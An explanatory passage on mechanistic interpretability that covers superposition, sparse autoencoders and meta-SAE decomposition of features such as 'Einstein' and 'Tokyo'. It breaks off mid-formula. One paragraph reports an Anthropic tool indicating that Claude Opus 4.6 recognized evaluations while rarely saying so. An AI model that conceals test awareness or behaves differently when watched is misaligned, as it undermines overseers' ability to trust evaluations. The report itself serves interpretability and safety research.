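# Breaking neural network features into parts, and finding a model's concepts from its answers

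## What a feature is and what it means to decompose one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Researchers in this field look for features, which are units inside the network whose meaning a person can state. One feature might track text about San Francisco, another mistakes in computer code, another Albert Einstein. Many features seem like they should have parts. The Einstein feature, for instance, might split into scientist, German and famous. Some researchers look for these parts by mathematically splitting a feature, which is a list of numbers inside the network, into simpler features. Others ask a model questions and work out from its answers which concepts go with an abstract property such as danger, evil or justice.

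### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. Every token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers for it, called an activation, which often has thousands of entries. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction is a fixed arrow in the same space. The dot product measures how far an activation points along a direction by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products.

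The idea that directions carry meaning goes back to work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as if one fixed direction stood for gender. Building on findings like this, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a network as representing features of its input as directions. In this picture, when several features are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. This is an informal statement of the linear representation hypothesis.

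*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which several language models arrange around a circle that no single direction can capture. The weak version avoids such counterexamples but is hard to refute. Even the word arithmetic was unreliable, since one well-known set of embeddings scored 75% on an early analogy test but under 30% on a larger one.

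Results also depend on how the researcher defines the feature. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, simple linear classifiers could distinguish black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When researchers trained the same kind of classifier to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99%. The network did encode the stones linearly, but by whose turn it was rather than by color.

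### Why single neurons mix concepts

In some layers, each number in the activation is the output of one neuron. Neurons in language models mostly don't stand for one concept each. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a tiny one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

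The standard explanation is superposition, which means the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, switching on one feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference stays low if most features are absent most of the time, since they are then seldom active together.

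Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) extends the theory by showing that the number of features can still be exponential in the number of neurons even if later layers must be able to read each feature with a linear operation.

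Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons are mixed, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that mixed neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues give an example. Suppose a network has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, with no superposition involved.

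Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, has recently gone much further and argued that the field misread its evidence. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes the main estimate, from a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate poles. It estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that most of the apparently arbitrary packing was generalization. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

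This contrasts sharply with older results for GPT-2, where automatic explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons. But as thezvi points out, the two numbers measure different things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is hopeful but allows that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about the finding and wrong about what it means. If the claim held, neurons could serve as units of analysis after all, but the question of whether they can be broken into parts would remain. One neuron Cammarata describes tracks the vindication a shopper feels when something cheap outperforms its pricier rival, which is hardly a simple idea.

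### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition hides features from anyone inspecting neurons one at a time, some method has to dig them out. Since 2023 the usual one has been the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It rebuilds each activation from a few features drawn from a very large set, its dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model of Anthropic's. Their SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is active on an activation x:

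$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Feature i has its own list of weights, wᵢ. The encoder takes the dot product of that list with the activation, adds a constant bᵢ, and replaces any negative result with zero (the ReLU step). A negative bᵢ works as a threshold, so that weak matches leave the feature switched off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

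Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the arrow that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active; F is the size of the dictionary and b a fixed offset. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the squared distance between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero. The constant λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity. Each strength fᵢ is multiplied by the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise shrink fᵢ and lengthen dᵢ to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

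The dictionary must have more features than the activation has dimensions to undo superposition. A list of activation values ordinarily doesn't determine a longer list of feature strengths. Sparsity makes it possible to recover the strengths, because few combinations of a handful of features fit any given activation.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of the model. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Newer designs often drop the penalty on feature strength, because it also makes the features that stay active too weak. A TopK SAE instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for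 each input, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature.

### Features and concepts

A feature in this sense is a direction with a rule for when it is active. A concept is a property that people or models can name and that an input may or may not have. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Position* and call a feature interpretable when its values follow the presence or absence of a single concept. Elhage and colleagues had considered defining features as human-understandable properties, but hesitated because a network that predicts protein structure might track something no person has yet thought of.

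Whether a feature matches a concept therefore has to be tested, and the match is usually rough. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that seemed to stand for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. But the feature did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places.

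A concept can also lack a feature of its own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when prompted, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A missing feature does not prove that the information is missing, since two broader features can together identify a specific thing. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would identify New York City.

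### Splitting, and the question of parts

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and changing that number changes the features. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same small model and compared their features for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data in ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. With 512 features, one feature covered all base64 text. With 4,096 there were three: one fired more strongly on letters, another fired more strongly on digits, and the third fired on strings that decode to readable text. With 16,384 there were many more.

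The finer features reflected real distinctions. The model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits cannot be followed by one that begins with a digit. The digit feature therefore gave digits a much lower weight in its predictions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues saw a single San Francisco feature become two and then eleven as the dictionary grew.

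Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some idealized set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries return a coarser version of that set. On that view, splitting is progress towards the basic units.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains why a larger dictionary might learn compounds of simple features instead of the simple features themselves. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary could learn one feature for each colour and each shape, six in all, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary could learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe the same square with one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine-feature dictionary. For example, suppose the penalty is the sum of the feature strengths,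 and "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, each present at strength 1. Using two separate features gives a penalty of 2. A single "blue square" feature of length one, pointing halfway between them, rebuilds the same activation at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41.

A dictionary can also split a property that has no parts. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports SAEs that split a single yes-or-no attribute, the order of two names in a sentence, into many features. In its toy case, where the data contain exactly two clusters, an SAE with enough randomly chosen features achieves a lower loss than the ideal SAE with two. This holds for any sparsity penalty, even with unlimited data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) describes a further complication, feature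 absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with L" doesn't activate on "lion" because a narrower lion feature activates instead.

All this turned a practical nuisance into a research question. If "blue square" is a compound, it should be possible to write its direction as a combination of simpler ones:

$$d \approx a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + \dots$$

where the u's are base features and the a's say how much of each to use. On its own that demand is empty, because enough independent directions can express any vector at all. The decomposition has to be sparse, with only a few of the a's different from zero, and the base features have to mean something. A feature with no such decomposition is atomic, a notion that later work has made formal. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE features are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which they call a meta-SAE.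 Their best-known result concerns the Einstein feature.

### Two routes to the parts of a concept

Decomposing vectors inside the model can expose structure that never appears in the model's answers and that no researcher thought to look for. It also yields directions that researchers can manipulate. But it requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems, and it finds only what its dictionary covers. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need roughly a billion live features before it had one dedicated to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The parts also come without names, so someone has to look at what activates each one and label it, for example as "scientist", and the label may be wrong.

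The alternative is to infer a model's concepts from its answers. A researcher might ask the model whether each of several hundred things is dangerous, ask separately whether each is fast, sharp or poisonous, and then see which of those properties predict the answers about danger. This works through an ordinary chat window, and the parts have names from the start. It also suits abstract properties, which may have no single feature to decompose.

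A model's answers cannot show how it arrives at them. A property can predict the answers without helping to produce them, and the results can change with the wording of the question. Asking a model to explain itself gives even weaker evidence. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, conclude that the explanations models write in plain language are more plausible than those from other methods but are not guaranteed to be faithful to the computation.

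Some of what happens inside a model never appears in its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that turns activations into English text. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. In ten of them, the tool's output indicated more than 5% of the time that the model recognized it was being tested, while in most of the evaluations the model almost never said so. The tool's text comes from a trained model and can be wrong, so these figures give reason to suspect that answers are incomplete but don't measure exactly what they leave out.

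### How researchers check a decomposition

Reconstruction error, the simplest check, measures how much of an activation or a feature's decoder direction is lost when its parts are added back together. A low error shows that the parts are sufficient, but not that they are the right ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 planted features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when allowed 20 active features per input, but 23.4% when allowed 50, even though allowing more active features makes reconstruction easier.

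In automatic interpretation, a language model reads text snippets that activate a feature, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description of the feature. A second model, the judge, tests the description by using it to predict where the feature fires. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. In an early scoring method called simulation, the judge had to guess the feature's strength on every token, which was expensive and lenient towards broad descriptions. In EleutherAI's detection test, the judge only has to identify which passages activate the feature.

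Its fuzzing test is closer to the token level. The judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and has to say which passages are marked correctly. For each feature, EleutherAI drew 70 examples across the range of activation strengths and marked the wrong tokens in 20 of them. A description that captures only the general topic should fail this test, because moving the marks doesn't change the topic. The judge did badly on the altered examples, even though EleutherAI had placed the false marks at random, which should have made them easy to spot. A decent overall score can therefore come mostly from recognizing the correctly marked examples.

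A more basic worry applies to all such scores. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which, in several settings, SAEs trained on language models with randomized weights scored about as well as SAEs trained on models with learned weights.

Steering tests whether a feature affects a model's behaviour. While the model is writing, the researcher adds the feature's direction to the model's activations, or fixes the feature at a chosen strength, and reads the output. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. A decomposition can be tested in the same way, by steering with one of the parts and checking whether the model behaves as the part's name predicts.

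Such a result is good evidence that the direction can produce the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model normally produces it that way, because an artificial push can act through a pathway the unmodified model doesn't use. Directions are also rarely exactly perpendicular, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, so pushing along one tends to affect others.

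### How researchers regard sparse autoencoders now

Researchers were enthusiastic about SAEs in 2023 and 2024 but grew more cautious after SAEs failed to beat simpler tools in large comparisons. Peng and colleagues review the main ones. On 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. In a test of steering, asking the model to mention a concept and training it further on examples both worked better than amplifying the matching feature. In response, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research lower priority.

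Peng and colleagues argue that in each of these defeats, the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to detect or produce it. SAEs have done better at finding concepts nobody had specified, such as which properties of a headline predict clicks. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend a supervised classifier for a known target and directions taken directly from activations for control. They see the best case for an SAE where a reusable vocabulary of features helps with many questions.

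Anthropic still uses SAEs. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, notes that the company's published safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview used SAE features, among other tools, to study the model's internal state during misaligned behaviour. Decomposing a feature is a search for unknown concepts in Peng and colleagues' sense, because nobody has a list of its parts beforehand. The poor results on known concepts therefore count less against decomposition than they first seem to.

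## The Einstein feature: training one autoencoder on another's features

An SAE trained on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a feature that fires on mentions of Albert Einstein. Although the feature responds to one easily named subject, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* that such a feature is a bundle of simpler ones. They published the work as a forum post in August 2024. Leask and colleagues, largely the same team, presented a fuller version at the machine learning conference ICLR in April 2025.

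The argument extends the "blue square" reasoning to real text. Text about Einstein is nearly always also about a scientist, a famous person and a German, so the sparsity penalty favours a single Einstein feature whose decoder direction contains some of each. If this happens often, the decoder directions of specific features should partly contain those of general features, and many specific features should share the same general ones.

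### Decoder directions as training data

The meta-SAE searches for those shared traces. For a feature with decoder direction d, it computes

$$\hat{d} = b + \sum_{k} g_k(d)\, u_k$$

where the u's are the directions of the base features, g says how strongly each one is active (zero for most of them), and b is a fixed offset. The meta-SAE never receives any text. Text matters only because it shaped the first SAE.

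Leask and colleagues trained their first SAE on 300 million tokens, using activations from about two-thirds of the way through GPT-2 small. It had 49,152 features, which gave the meta-SAE 49,152 training examples. Because that is very little data, they trained the meta-SAE for 2,000 passes over it. The meta-SAE had 2,304 base features, about one for every 21 directions it had to reconstruct, so it could not memorize each direction and had to find directions that many features shared.

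Each feature could use four base features on average. The team enforced this with a BatchTopK rule, which pools the strengths from a batch of n examples and keeps the 4n largest. One feature can therefore use a single base feature while another uses six.

### How much the parts recover

A small example shows how to measure the quality of such a decomposition. Take a feature whose decoder direction has length one and consists of two base features at right angles to each other:

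$$d = 0.8\,u_1 + 0.6\,u_2$$

By Pythagoras, the feature's squared length is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If the meta-SAE keeps only the first base feature, the leftover is 0.6u₂, which has a squared length of 0.36, so the decomposition explains 64% of the feature and loses 36%. If the meta-SAE kept both parts, it would lose nothing.

Over all 49,152 directions, the meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance, measured as the directions' squared distance from their average. The unexplained part of a direction is typically about two-thirds as long as its full difference from the average (√0.445 ≈ 0.67). By comparison, in the 768-dimensional space of GPT-2 small's activations, the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5% of another random direction. The SAE's features clearly share a lot of structure, but the parts leave out nearly half of what distinguishes them.

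### The parts of Einstein

The Einstein feature used six base features. The table lists them with their strengths, next to the existing SAE features most similar to the Einstein feature. Similarity means cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Base features in the meta-SAE (strength) | Closest features in an SAE with 3,072 features (cosine similarity) | Closest features in the same SAE, with 49,152 features (cosine similarity) |
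|---|---|---|
| science and scientists (0.31) | economics, maths or physics (0.39) | "physics" (0.50) |
| prominent figures (0.30) | science and scientists (0.39) | famous scientists and philosophers (0.49) |
| cosmic and astronomical terms (0.25) | prominent figures (0.37) | "astronomer" (0.47) |
| German names, places and words (0.21) | Germany or Germans (0.31) | Edison (0.47) |
| electricity and energy (0.20) | astronomical terms (0.30) | famous writers and philosophers (0.45) |
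| words starting with a capital E (0.19) | WikiLeaks, Airbnb and other organizations (0.29) | "scientist" (0.43) |

Most of the parts make sense, but they don't describe Einstein especially well. The physics part covers electricity and energy, where a person would have said relativity. Bussmann and colleagues point out that relativity and quantum mechanics are rarer concepts, and a dictionary of 2,304 parts has little room for rare ones. The capital E part describes only how his name is spelled.

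If the six base features were perpendicular and all the directions had length one, the features would account for about 0.37 of the Einstein direction, the sum of their squared strengths. The features probably overlap somewhat, so the true share will differ, but much of the Einstein direction seems to lie outside all six.

Other decompositions mix obvious parts with puzzling ones. A rugby feature split into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, and activities in general. A feature for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The team describes its examples as slightly cherry-picked. The most frequently used base feature was active on 2% of the SAE's features, more than ten times the average, and had no clear meaning. The team suspects it represents an average direction that compensates for what the other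 base features explain badly.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the names automatically. It first described the SAE features. Then, for each base feature, it took the descriptions and top examples of all the SAE features that used that base feature and described what they had in common.

To check their results, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options were random features, though, so a rough match of topic was often enough. For example, "scientist, famous, German" is enough to tell Einstein from rugby but might not be enough to tell him from Max Planck. The test also doesn't measure whether GPT-2 uses the parts in its own computation.

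### Splitting as the addition of parts

The same method shows what happens when a feature splits. Bussmann and colleagues trained a single meta-SAE on the decoder directions of eight SAEs, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. In the SAE with 24,576 features, one feature fires on the word "talk" and uses one base feature, for talking and speaking. The next larger SAE has seven features for the word. One fires on "talk" as the first word of a sentence and adds a base feature for imperative verbs. Another fires on "let's talk about" and adds base features for "let's" and for introducing a topic. A third fires on phrases like "talking point" and "talking head" and adds a base feature for verbs used as adjectives and one for profanity, which makes less sense.

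So the narrower features look like the broad one with extra parts attached. The team acknowledges that the experiment's design encourages this pattern. A direction that appears in several of the eight SAEs appears several times in the meta-SAE's training data, which favors giving it its own base feature. Broad features recur across SAE sizes more than narrow ones do, so they tend to look simple.

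### Moving Tokyo to France

If the parts are real, changing one should change the model's behaviour in a specific way. Bussmann and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small's knowledge of cities. The model writes poorly about cities, so they compared the probabilities it gave to particular next words, such as "Japan", "France" and "Egypt" after "Tokyo is a city in the country of".

Replacing the whole Tokyo feature with the Paris feature made the model place Tokyo in France and Europe, and give its language as French and its currency as the euro. The meta-SAE split the Tokyo feature into four parts and the Paris feature into five, with "city" in both, which allowed finer edits. The team removed the Tokyo feature's parts for cities, names starting with T, and Japan, and added a part for words typical of Romance languages. The model then favored French and the euro for Tokyo but still placed it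 in Japan and Asia.

The edit also came close to changing the country. Before it, the model gave "Japan" a probability more than 300 times that of "France", and afterwards the ratio was about 2.7. The team found recipes for four of the 15 possible ways to change one or more of four attributes, and none of these recipes changed the language without the currency. One recipe, which moved Tokyo to France but left it in Asia, relied on a part for the letters "-us". The team offers an explanation but calls it unsatisfying.

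They found the recipes by trying every combination of the two cities' parts, so some may have worked by luck. They also tested only three cities and did not measure how the edits affected the rest of the model's behaviour. The experiment shows that the parts allow some edits that the whole features don't, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-2 stores a city's language, country and currency as separate parts.

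### Stitching one dictionary into another

The idea of a meta-SAE grew out of a companion experiment on what a larger SAE gains. Larger SAEs rebuild activations more accurately. This could be because they have features for things a smaller SAE lacks entirely, or because they describe the same things with narrower features. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested this by moving features from one SAE into another.

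They took an SAE with 768 features and one with 1,536, both trained on the same activations. For each feature in the larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. Then they inserted the larger SAE's features into the smaller SAE one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error.

A feature's similarity to its best match in the smaller SAE predicted well whether inserting it would lower the error. Of the 657 features whose best match had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less, 628 lowered the error, while 598 of the 879 with a closer match raised it. Closely matched features tend to raise the error because the smaller SAE already represents the same information, so the reconstruction includes it twice. Bussmann and Leask called the dissimilar features novel and the similar ones reconstruction features. They counted 43% as novel in this pair and put the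 usual share at about 35%.

One novel feature fires on "make sure". The closest feature in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of 0.35, concerns words like "suggest" and "note". Both SAEs rebuilt activations less accurately where "make sure" appeared, but the smaller one's error rose twice as much. Adding all 657 novel features to the smaller SAE cut its overall error by almost 10%.

The smaller SAE already covers the information in the reconstruction features, so a researcher has to remove the old versions before inserting the new ones. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of features above the similarity threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. Most swaps reduced the number of active features, although they often raised the error. By adding novel features first and then swapping the rest, the team could move step by step from a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288.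 They repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features and a threshold of 0.4, which they chose after looking at the data.

That threshold matters because similarity to a single feature is a crude test of novelty. A "blue square" feature halfway between perpendicular "blue" and "square" directions has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just enough to count as a reconstruction. An equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing new. The error measurement partly guards against this, since inserting a pure mixture should reduce the error very little.

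The Einstein feature counts as novel because its closest match in the SAE with 3,072 features has a similarity of 0.39, far below the 0.7 cutoff. That SAE does have its own features for science, famous people and Germany, but a feature can contain familiar parts and still add something those parts lack.

The team became interested in mixtures because some reconstruction features closely matched several features of the smaller SAE at once. Ordinary splitting does not produce that pattern, which suggested that larger dictionaries also merge features. The team used the meta-SAE to find out what the merged features were made of.

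Bussmann and Leask also collected novel features from SAEs of several sizes into one dictionary, which they named Frankenstein's SAE. With about 40,000 features, it rebuilt activations with less error than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. But it also used more features per token, which by itself reduces error. A version with 10,485 features had about 110 active per token, against 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288.

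### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They conclude that SAEs don't find such a set. Stitching shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, since larger ones contain information they lack. The meta-SAE shows that features of the larger SAEs often have parts. A bigger dictionary therefore covers more but also merges features, and no size avoids both problems.

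The evidence on uniqueness is more mixed. When the team compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a match above the 0.7 threshold. EleutherAI found that SAEs started from different random numbers can learn different features, but it notes earlier work in which SAEs with the older penalty on feature strength, the kind used here, were fairly stable. Leask and colleagues' evidence against uniqueness is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses.

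They advise trying several SAE sizes and using the one that suits the task. When they used single SAE features to classify text on eight datasets, the best size varied by dataset. They note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such units do exist, and report that many features recur across SAEs of very different sizes.

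### Are the parts more basic?

The conclusion that features are not atomic depends on the parts being simpler than the features they make up. The team acknowledges that the decomposition is lossy and says that Einstein is greater than the sum of his parts. What the decomposition misses may be unique to Einstein, or it may have parts that a dictionary of 2,304 entries was too small to include.

Bussmann and colleagues also question whether the parts are at a lower level than the original feature. "Man" is a component of Einstein in one sense, but Einstein is more specific and may be the more useful unit for explaining what a model does with a sentence about relativity. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trains SAEs with a penalty on features that are easy to decompose, but likewise accepts that Einstein may belong in the dictionary.

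The team borrows a distinction from the philosophy of concepts. On the containment view, a complex concept has other concepts as parts. On the inferential view, it is only related to them in special ways, such as by the inference from "Einstein" to "scientist". A meta-SAE cannot distinguish the two because it detects only overlap between directions. The directions for Paris, Tokyo and Cairo would overlap if each contained a "city" direction, but they would also overlap if the model merely placed similar things near one another.

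A reader commenting on *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* also worried that someone could train a small, lossy meta-SAE even on an ideal dictionary, as long as it could discard some rare properties with little loss. A member of the team replied that the features of an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. The 55% figure supports this reply insofar as it shows that these features are far from unrelated. But the reply assumes that ideal features would not resemble one another, and someone who takes Paris and Tokyo as basic units has no reason to accept that.

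The team's most damaging caution is that the meta-SAE may be unnecessary. A researcher could instead take an existing smaller SAE and use sparse linear regression to select the few features that best rebuild the Einstein direction. The team never ran the regression but thinks the results might look much the same. The table gives some support to this, since four of Einstein's six parts have close counterparts among the nearest features in the SAE with 3,072 features. The nearest features in the full SAE are less useful as parts because they include similar people, such as Edison.

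A further test supports this suspicion. The team replaced each base feature's direction with the most similar direction from a small ordinary SAE and retrained only the encoder. Reconstruction became only slightly worse. But the two methods do not group features identically. The team linked pairs of features in the large SAE that shared a base feature, then separately linked pairs that resembled the same feature in the small SAE, adjusting the threshold so that both sets had the same number of links. Only about 29% of the links coincided.

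A commenter suggested one reason a meta-SAE's features might differ from an ordinary SAE's. An ordinary SAE trains on activations from text, so common subjects get more weight. A meta-SAE weights every decoder direction equally, however rarely its feature fires, so it should have coarser base features for common subjects and finer ones for rare subjects. Neither weighting is obviously right.

If regression would work as well, the claim that features have parts does not depend on one unusual training method. But the base features then look like the features of any small dictionary. The team says it would not be surprised if the base features were no more atomic than those of an ordinary SAE of the same size. The sparsity penalty that merges "blue" and "square" also acts on small dictionaries.

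Part of the structure may also come from how the first SAE was trained. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used meta-SAEs to compare standard and Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary has to rebuild the activation using only its own features, which protects general features from absorption. For the largest dictionaries, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of standard SAEs and 42% for Matryoshka SAEs. Since both kinds were trained on the same model, some of the compounding in standard SAEs must come from their training objective.

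### Running the method on its own output

The base features have decoder directions too, so a researcher could train another SAE on those. A reader of the forum post proposed this and expected it to lose still more information, which seems right. At the same ratio of examples to base features, the 2,304 directions would support only about 108 new base features, which can span at most 108 of the 768 dimensions. If the second round also kept 55% of the variance, the two rounds together would keep roughly 0.55 × 0.55, or 30%.

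It is also unclear where to stop breaking features into parts. Bussmann and colleagues note that a meta-SAE as large as the original SAE would learn the same features again. The size of the meta-SAE therefore determines how fine the parts are, as the size of the first SAE did for the features. Meta-SAEs may themselves learn common combinations of combinations, and the team does not claim that stacking more of them would reach ever more basic units.

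Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, built a two-level version for models that process images as well as text. They train both SAEs together, so the second influences which features the first learns. Bussmann and colleagues treat "scientist" as a part of Einstein, while Zhao and colleagues treat "vehicle" as a category above "truck" and "jeep". The mathematics is the same, since a direction that many features share can count as their common part or their common category.

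Joint training made the groups more coherent. On ImageNet photographs, Zhao and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the features in each group were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.78 with joint training and 0.63 when they stopped the two SAEs from influencing each other. In steering tests, the intended concept appeared in 71% of image descriptions when the researchers amplified a whole group, compared with 60% for the best single feature and 11% with no steering. The paper describes how to add further levels, but the experiments use only two.

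## Training features that resist decomposition

The Einstein experiment applied a meta-SAE to a finished dictionary, so it could show that features had parts but could not change the features. In April 2026 Levinson, an independent researcher, trained the meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalized the main SAE for each decoder direction that the meta-SAE could rebuild. The penalty is meant to produce features that each represent one concept. Steering a model with a feature that mixes two concepts causes unintended effects from the second.

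### The penalty

Let dᵢ be the decoder direction of feature i in the main SAE, and d̂ᵢ the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it. The penalty for that feature is

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The penalty is 1 when the meta-SAE reconstructs a direction perfectly, and it shrinks as the error grows, at a rate set by the constant σ². For a direction of length one and σ² = 1, a squared error of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 0.90. If the meta-SAE recovers nothing, the error is 1 and the penalty is still 0.37. With σ² = 0.3, the penalties are 0.72 and 0.04, which separates the two cases much more sharply.

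The main SAE's loss is its ordinary loss plus the average penalty over all n features:

$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The constant λ₂ sets the weight of the penalty. The ordinary loss is mostly reconstruction error because a BatchTopK rule fixes the number of active features.

### Taking turns

Training alternates between the two networks. The main SAE trains for ten steps on the language model's activations while the meta-SAE stays fixed. Then the meta-SAE trains for five steps on the main SAE's current decoder directions.

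During the main SAE's turn, no gradient passes through the meta-SAE. A gradient says how each number in a network should change to alter the loss. Here training treats d̂ᵢ as a fixed point, so the penalty pushes dᵢ in the direction

$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, p_i\, (d_i - \hat{d}_i)$$

which is straight away from its reconstruction and towards regions the base features don't yet cover. If the penalty could also change the meta-SAE's weights, training could lower it by making the meta-SAE worse at rebuilding, without improving a single feature. The push is strongest when the squared error equals σ²/2. It fades for directions that the meta-SAE rebuilds almost perfectly or very badly.

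During its own training turn, the meta-SAE adapts to the main SAE's new directions. A superficial change to those directions, such as shifting them all the same way, therefore lowers the penalty only briefly.

### The phi coefficient

To measure whether the features had become more independent, Levinson looked at how often they fire together. The phi coefficient, φ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. If feature i fires on Nᵢ of n tokens, feature j on Nⱼ, and both on Nᵢⱼ, then

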